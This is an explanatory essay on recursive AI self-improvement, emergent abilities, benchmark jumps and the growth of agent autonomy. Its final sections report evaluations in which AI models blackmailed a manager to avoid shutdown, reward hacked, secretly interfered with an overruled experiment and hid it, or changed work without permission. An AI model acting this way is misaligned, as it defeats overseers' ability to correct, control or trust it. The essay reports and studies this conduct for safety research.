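Automating half the work can at most double the speed of research, while automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold and 99% at most a hundredfold. So research effort doesn't rise in proportion to A while people still do a substantial part of the work, but automating the last few tasks can increase it enormously. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. Its model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Ord's point about generation time is a reason to treat that date with caution.

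Automation may also be uneven. AI agents are best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. But if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, agents can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall when the easy part is finished. They also warn that AI could improve rapidly at AI research but much more slowly at other work.

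### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort triples in a year and efficiency also triples, r is 1. If efficiency instead rises ninefold (two triplings), r is 2.

Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the range also included values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the underlying data very imperfect.

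The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect show why. Estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency run from 1.5 times, for the initial training of small models, to 10 times, for the whole process of making a model. Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the lowest growth rate for efficiency by the highest for staff gives an r of about 0.4, and dividing the highest for efficiency by the lowest for staff gives about 3.3. These extremes combine figures that measure different things, and nobody proposes either as a serious estimate, but the threshold lies well inside the range.

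The past record is also hard to interpret because computing power grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. In that case, r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much they achieve, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

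Davidson and Houlden (2025) nonetheless make forecasts in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, though they call their numbers guesses. They give such an explosion about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers, writing in a personal capacity, warned governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A summary of their paper, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, leads with reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level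 supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days.

A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it measures AI's share of the work, not how quickly AI improves. By the formula for stubborn tasks, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go at most 35% faster. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. Spending figures don't measure how quickly AI improves either. In a September post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily use of AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He suspects that the last steep climb began when staff got access to a new model. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but a company can spend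 much more on research without getting results sooner.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has looked at results more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because that version was already highly optimised.

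*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly strips the low branches and is then of little use unless somebody builds one that can reach higher. So even if an agent does a lot of work one month, progress may be slower the next.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to work out whether the loop is already above its threshold. In their model, growth accelerates if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

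return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

They put the first at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year. They put the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

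To see what had happened in practice, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounding. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

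The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, as one of their sources estimates, and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop has already crossed it. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would work out to only 2–4% a point.

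The September paper expresses more concern. Its central estimates of r are about 1.2 to 1.9, according to a Chinese news report by Dong Jing (董静, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*). If AI research became fully automated and returns like these continued, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's progress would then take about five weeks. In the simple model with β at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, a tenfold increase in pace takes about seven years if r is 1.2 and about two years if r is 1.9. So even within the paper's range, governments could follow the transition if r is low but might miss it if r is high.

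Full automation has not happened yet. The paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028 (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). It also says that an explosion may not follow. Limited hardware, the difficulty of automating all the work and diminishing returns are among the things it says could stop one, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, which cites the news site Axios (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

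### What carries over from the pile

Self-improving AI has a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction, at least in these models. Parts that are harmless separately can also become critical together, as heaps of uranium bricks do, and Burtsev shows that this can happen with companies that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and learning from the other adds 0.4 to each. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which a regulator who examined them one at a time would miss.

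We don't know as much about AI self-improvement as Fermi knew about chain reactions. His equation held for every pile that anyone could build, and he measured k during construction. The equation for AI is one of several that economists have tried, and the data are consistent with values of r above or below 1. A rising benchmark score can't show whether AI has crossed the threshold because, as Burtsev points out, large investments can produce rapid progress below it, and a loop that has just crossed it may look like ordinary progress for some time.

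AI is also less predictable than Fermi's pile because AI systems change the strength of their own loop. In the pile, k changed only when somebody moved a rod or a block. More capable AI systems can take over more of the research, which could push the loop past the threshold without anyone deciding to do so. Progress also becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, which could bring the loop back below the threshold.

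A nuclear chain reaction is far faster than AI development. A nuclear bomb goes through about eighty generations in roughly a millionth of a second. Eighty generations of AI models, at three months each, would take twenty years. Even if the cycle became ten times as fast, people would have about nine days between generations. That is far longer than in a bomb, though it may be too little time to test a new system properly.

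None of the quantities in these models measures autonomy. Software could become a thousand times as efficient while people still chose every goal and approved every experiment, and the loop in Burtsev's model can include human researchers. But the loop gives developers a reason to grant AI systems more autonomy. When AI does most of the research, waiting for a person to check it becomes one of the bottlenecks, and a company trying to stay ahead will be tempted to check less. Anthropic's 26% already refers to work that people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people run a greater risk of losing control of AI systems if those systems become able to build their own successors. In that case, people would have lost control gradually, as they stopped checking one kind of task after another.

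## Do abilities appear suddenly in AI systems?

Comparisons with apes and uranium provide only indirect evidence about AI. Researchers can also study AI systems directly, and since 2022 they have argued about whether new abilities appear suddenly in language models.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers enlarge a model and train it for longer, so they can forecast it well in advance. Scores on particular tasks improve much less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing,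 while some with 70 billion or more did far better.

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, because those scores stay flat as the models grow. In one of their cases, GPT-3 couldn't reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The flat scores led its developers to suggest that its basic design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had much the same design and was about three times as large, later beat chance on the same test.

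### The combination lock

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has L digits and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong digits = L × (1 − p)

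As p rises, the number of wrong digits falls in a straight line. The chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply, as it did for the agent that needed fifty correct steps in a row. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares this to a combination lock in his letter *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. With ten digits, the figures work out like this:

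| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of right digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Someone who marks only whole answers sees the model go from hopeless to reliable, while the number of right digits has merely doubled.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly in the GPT-3 family. When they marked each answer to multiplication and addition problems right or wrong, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance, but by too little for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two scoring rules accounted for over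 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives a multiple-choice answer either full marks or none, so a model that puts 26% on a wrong option and 24% on the right one gets nothing, but a small shift toward the right option can give it full marks.

This explains the arithmetic cases well, and Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility, but it probably doesn't explain everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the right option on MMLU and on a similar Chinese test. Even on this gradual measure, performance rose sharply only once a model's loss had fallen below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

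Counting digits isn't a neutral measure either. If the right answer is 5,000, then 4,999 has four wrong digits and 9,000 has only one, although 9,000 is a far worse answer. In practice, the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. A safe stays shut until all ten digits are right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that smooth measures may partly reflect hindsight, because researchers tend to look for them only after a jump has surprised them.

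Ng draws a much bolder conclusion from the lock. His young children had just tried to trick him at hide-and-seek, with a stage whisper loud enough for him to hear the plan. If AI ever learns to deceive people, he expects the ability to develop just as visibly and is sure that people "will see it coming from far away". Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, similarly used the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in its article about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. But gradual progress gives warning only to people who are already measuring it. Partial success on a ten-digit answer is easy to measure by counting the correct digits. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts of a successful deception, so a model could master most of them before any test recorded a success.

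### Abrupt changes during training

Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. An ability can also appear partway through a single model's training, and the way tests are scored explains less of the apparent jump in that case.

The best-known example comes from arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all the division problems on a clock with 97 hours and tested it on the other half. The network had practically memorised the first half within 1,000 training steps, but it showed very little ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. The researchers called this late leap grokking.

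Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a similar network that had learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turns each number into an angle on a circle. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score built from terms like this one, where k is a whole number:

cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) ÷ 113)

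The network adds the numbers by adding angles, which wrap around after a full turn just as the sums wrap around at 113. The cosine is largest when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, as it is for the right answer. The network combines five values of k, which makes that answer stand out clearly from the rest.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it in earlier snapshots of the network. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circle method developed steadily while the test results stayed flat. The test results jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers. A setting called weight decay caused this removal by continually shrinking the weights, which favours the solution that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the test results never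 jumped.

So the test results changed suddenly, but the mechanism behind them had formed gradually. This is only partly reassuring, because Nanda and colleagues had to work out the model's finished method before they could measure progress towards it, and they admit that they can't predict when the sudden change will happen. Researchers still typically work backwards in this way, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

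Ordinary language models also change abruptly during training, and the change is visible in the loss, which is about as smooth a measure as anyone has. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training at Anthropic. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier words it draws on. An induction head finds the last place where the current word appeared and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", "Dursley" becomes more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

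These heads formed in a narrow window, when the models had been trained on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For large models, that is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text in a passage to predict what came next. Before the window, they typically gave the right next token at most about 16% more probability late in a passage than near the beginning, compared with about 50% more afterwards. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss. It also made the models worse at some predictions, such as the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" in a passage that repeatedly mentions the Dursleys.

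Several experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. Single-layer models can't normally form these heads, and they hardly improved. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, they improved too. Removing the heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of the ability. For large models the evidence is only correlational, in some cases based on about 15 snapshots. "Abrupt" is also relative, since the change spanned 2.5 billion tokens, more than a person could read in a lifetime.

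### Does chance decide?

Some jumps may be real, and work since 2025 suggests that their timing is partly luck. Developers fill a network with random numbers before training begins, and a different set can lead to a different result even when everything else is the same.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. They trained 200 models of each size from different random starts. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few landed in between. The share that did well rose fairly gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

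Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a model with some ability at one size, and 70% do at the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and in that case will probably conclude that the ability appears at the larger size. There is also a 24% chance that both fail, a 14% chance that both succeed and a 6% chance that only the smaller one succeeds. Developers of the largest models can't afford the hundreds of runs needed to measure these success rates.

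Both sides of the earlier dispute were therefore partly wrong. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the jumps. But an ability doesn't always first appear at the same size. They found a minimum size below which no copy succeeds, well below the size at which most copies do, so some models may, by chance, already have an ability that seems out of reach at their size.

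In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Its probability for the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one snapshot and the next, at a different point in each run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some smaller models never learned the task.

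To find out what had changed, they took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the snapshot just after a leap and imposed them on the snapshot just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could. It already had everything else it needed and lacked only attention to the right parts of the input.

So researchers can estimate how likely a model of a given size is to learn such a skill, and can sometimes identify the missing piece, but they can't predict when the skill will appear. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters doing simple tasks. Broader skills may develop more smoothly because they depend on many such pieces, which models learn at different times.

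### Steady trends and a steep one

The largest models improve steadily on some measures and very abruptly on others. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Epoch puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The formula for discontinuities then gives:

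(167 − 150) ÷ 14 − 1.08 years elapsed ≈ 0.13 years

Astra was about seven weeks ahead of trend, which is nothing like the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later cut some of the recent figures by up to 20%. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019, so the trend had become steeper without an obvious break. Even so, doubling every 89 days means a seventeenfold increase in a year. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The newest models may be beyond that,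 so this measure can't show whether they are still on trend.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, look completely different. An AI agent gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal of each game. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by 3 September, Astra had reached 62.7% in the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same interface. The foundation calls this a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, though it doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

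These results are compatible, partly because the index averages over many tests, so a leap in one hardly moves it. The foundation also designs its tests around things that people can do and current AI cannot. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero almost by definition, and they can rise very quickly once models reach its level of difficulty. ARC Prize also observes a "binary-like pattern" in the games, where a model that has grasped how a game works plays it about as efficiently as a person. A slightly better understanding can therefore turn a failure into a nearly perfect result.

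Expressing the scores as odds shows how much of the jump depends on the scale. The table includes a July result that the foundation published in *Claude Opus 5*.

| Model and date | Score | As odds | Doublings of the odds since March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, at the March release | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 | 8.4 |

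The odds doubled about every three weeks both before and after July, so on this scale the jump is a steady, extremely fast climb. This is limited evidence, because it rests on three models from two companies, and the score depends on how efficiently a model plays as well as on whether it wins. Choosing a scale after seeing the data also allows the kind of hindsight that critics of smooth measures object to. In March, nobody could have known that the odds would double every three weeks. The test is also only six months old, so there is no earlier trend for working out how many years of progress the jump represents.

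On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% on the same benchmark in a different harness, the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. Switching to the adapter cut costs and raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning turned off. The 99.9% came from a setting slightly below the highest.

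The news site TNW points out, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so both the model and the software differed. The software alone makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and condensed its history, Sol solved all six levels.

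The 99.9% score therefore shows that Astra could already play these games almost perfectly and that much of what held it back was its memory. It is not a later point on the curve from 0.5% to 62.7%. It also means that the Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, so the March models may have been better than 0.5% suggests.

### In which sense was it sudden?

Abilities can appear suddenly inside a system. Induction heads form during a small part of training, and a Pythia model can improve sharply between one saved snapshot and the next. A new harness takes effect even faster, improving what the whole system can do as soon as somebody switches it on. But the changes researchers have traced inside models are narrow skills, such as copying a sequence. None of these experiments shows a broad ability, let alone a will, forming in one step.

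Sudden jumps on individual measures are common, and they can mean very different things. A jump in the share of arithmetic problems answered entirely correctly may reflect only steady improvement in accuracy on each digit. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was a real and very rapid gain on a demanding test, while the broader index stayed close to its trend.

Change can seem sudden even to observers who know the subject well. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 built it to track how many moves AI needs in games compared with people. Before its launch, they expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could solve. Within six months, Astra, in the adapter harness, was using fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

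None of these was a jump in autonomy. The agents that scored 0.5% in March chose every move themselves, as Astra did in September, but they chose badly. Astra had to discover each game's goal, but the designers had set that goal. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs, and saw no evidence that it tried to break out of the sandbox. If autonomy instead means the hardest task a system can finish alone, METR's horizons show a steady rise in autonomy, and ARC-AGI-3 shows a steep one within a small world of games.

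The closest thing to a sudden change in behavior is an experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Nanda and colleagues cite. Making a model as little as 30% larger could be enough for it to start reward hacking, which means earning its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The larger model still earned the reward its designers had set, but in a different way.

A jump in ability changes how much autonomy a permission gives an AI system in practice. Suppose a company lets an agent work unsupervised overnight. The permission hardly matters if the agent always gets stuck after ten minutes. But if a new model or harness keeps the agent going until morning, it will make hundreds of unchecked decisions under a permission that the company hasn't reconsidered.

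## How have AI systems actually come to act on their own?

People gave AI systems most of their autonomy, in small steps and usually for good reasons. Developers trained models on longer tasks, engineers wrote software that keeps a model running, customers connected models to their files and accounts, and users stopped checking every action. An agent that works unsupervised overnight depends on all four changes.

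### How people handed over the work

An agent's persistence comes largely from training. A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to see a job through. It develops that tendency through reinforcement learning on long tasks. For instance, developers let the model work on a software repair over hundreds of steps and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. Suppose each approach to the repair has an independent 10% chance of working. A model that gives up after one approach earns the reward 10% of the time, while a model that tries up to ten earns it 65% of the time. Training therefore favours models that keep trying, even if nobody writes a rule against giving up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven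 as developers train them to be more effective.

The harness keeps giving such a model new results to respond to, for hours if necessary. Some harnesses give the model a lot of freedom. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenClaw, a harness for personal use that gives agents broad permissions, and Project Vend, in which an agent runs a small shop in an office.

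Each tool or password an agent is given lets it do more without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Nearly half were software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action in isolation, so it may have missed safeguards elsewhere or mistaken simulated actions for real ones.

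The best measurements of how closely people supervise an agent come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | From | To | What Anthropic compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | late September 2025 and early January 2026 |
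| sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% | users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% | users with around 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| human interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | Anthropic's own staff, August and December 2025 |

The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so most people were still working closely with the agent. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

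Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance than beginners do, but they interrupt the agent more often. A beginner who checks each action beforehand rarely has reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic regards this as active supervision, and it may be, but the figures don't show whether users catch the mistakes that matter. On complicated tasks, Claude also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. The agent's autonomy is therefore limited partly by the model's own behavior, which could change with a new model.

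Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The figures end in early 2026 and cover one company's product. In a later analysis that runs to April, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

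### Why tools become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could avoid much of the danger by building tools instead of agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

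Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one step in a program. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows in nearly all software, so they can always have the program explain the result instead of acting on it. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and he saw no reason for a system that only displays its conclusions to trick anybody.

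He was right that the steps can be separated. A current model only outputs a request for an action, and the harness either executes the request or blocks it. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. Anyone with access to a model can write a harness that executes its requests, and the model's developer may never find out.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that people will make this change because agents are more useful. Nobody wants good directions for their own sake; they want to arrive. A person who has to approve every step also slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the system gets faster. Suppose a person needs five minutes to check each step:

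| Model's time per step | Total with checking | Gain from dropping the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 65 minutes | 1.08 times as fast |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | twice as fast |
| 10 seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 31 times as fast |

A company loses almost nothing by checking a slow model's output, but when the model is fast, a competitor that doesn't check can do a month's work in a day. AI systems gradually become autonomous this way, even if nobody wants them to.

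Human checking may also stop helping as AI improves. Gwern's example is chess in which each player has a computer. At first grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the program did most of the playing and people picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is good evidence about chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but in office work the person often knows something the agent doesn't. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason people interrupted Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

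Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop. Similarly, a medical trial that adjusts as results come in can reach an answer with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. His short proof is that an agent that only answers questions is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

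The proof holds only for performance on the task, so a buyer who also counts the damage from a wrong action may reasonably prefer the tool. The broader claim about intelligence has held up less well than the economic one, because language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text that they didn't choose. But that text describes people making plans and pursuing goals, and Gwern says he took the danger within tools more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. Developers then trained such models to act and put them in harnesses. Gwern predicted better than Karnofsky whether companies would build agents.

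An AI system used only as a tool can still be unsafe. Its summary may leave out a serious drawback, and a user who trusts it may not look for one. When thousands of drivers follow the same program's directions, the program changes the traffic almost as if it controlled the cars.

### Would an agent want to survive?

An agent that follows its instructions closely is less worrying than one with aims of its own, and the aim people mention most is staying alive. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that AI has no reason to acquire this aim. Like Andreessen, they trace such drives to natural selection, which AI never went through. They add that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, is only a means of reaching goals and does not supply them, so AI can serve whatever goals people set.

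They support this with examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance when competing for mates. If intelligence itself produced a drive to dominate, both sexes should show it.

The usual reply doesn't involve instincts. It is the argument that staying switched on and acquiring resources serve almost any goal, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent, and that it will succeed unless somebody switches it off. Let h be the chance of that happening, and c the cost to the agent of preventing it, including any penalty:

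expected value if the agent does nothing = 1 − h

expected value if it prevents the shutdown = 1 − c

The agent does better by preventing the shutdown whenever c is less than h. This is true even if the agent has no fear of death, as long as its plan depends on it staying on. An agent has little reason to resist during a short task, because an interruption is unlikely. If the chance of being switched off is 1% an hour, h is 1% for a one-hour task but 63% for a hundred-hour task. The argument therefore gets stronger as developers train agents for longer work.

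It still doesn't show that a trained agent will resist shutdown. A language model doesn't necessarily make this calculation, and training can penalize resistance or reward a model for accepting a shutdown. Zador and LeCun are probably right that AI won't inherit an animal's drive for power. They also claim that AI will serve the goals people set, but that depends on whether developers can instil those goals and no others.

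### A test in invented companies

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The models worked as email agents in simulated companies, with access to sensitive information. In one scenario that The Decoder described, a model found evidence that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown, although nobody had told it to do harm.

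Models from different companies behaved similarly. According to Fortune (2025), they normally refused harmful requests, but some turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when they had no ethical way to reach their goals. The researchers took the consistency across developers as a sign of a general risk with agents built on language models.

The scenarios may have invited this behaviour. As in a thriller, the model finds a threat and a secret in the same inbox and has no decent way out. A model that learned from fiction may simply continue the plot. Anthropic stressed that it had set up the tests to force a choice. The results therefore don't establish how often an agent in a real office would blackmail its manager. They do show that the safety training of the time didn't reliably prevent blackmail when the opportunity arose, as it could in a real office, where inboxes also contain secrets.

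Anthropic later reported that Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so in the same evaluation. If the improvement is real, a capable agent doesn't have to be one that protects itself by any means. But the system card (a developer's published safety report) for Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, describes many clear cases in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the scores as a guide to real emergencies. The artificial setting weakens the evidence from the newer models as much as the evidence from Opus 4.

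In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory, running each one 20 times. In the scenario, the agent had objected to an experiment that would damage a model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The other ten never interfered in secret, but each sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

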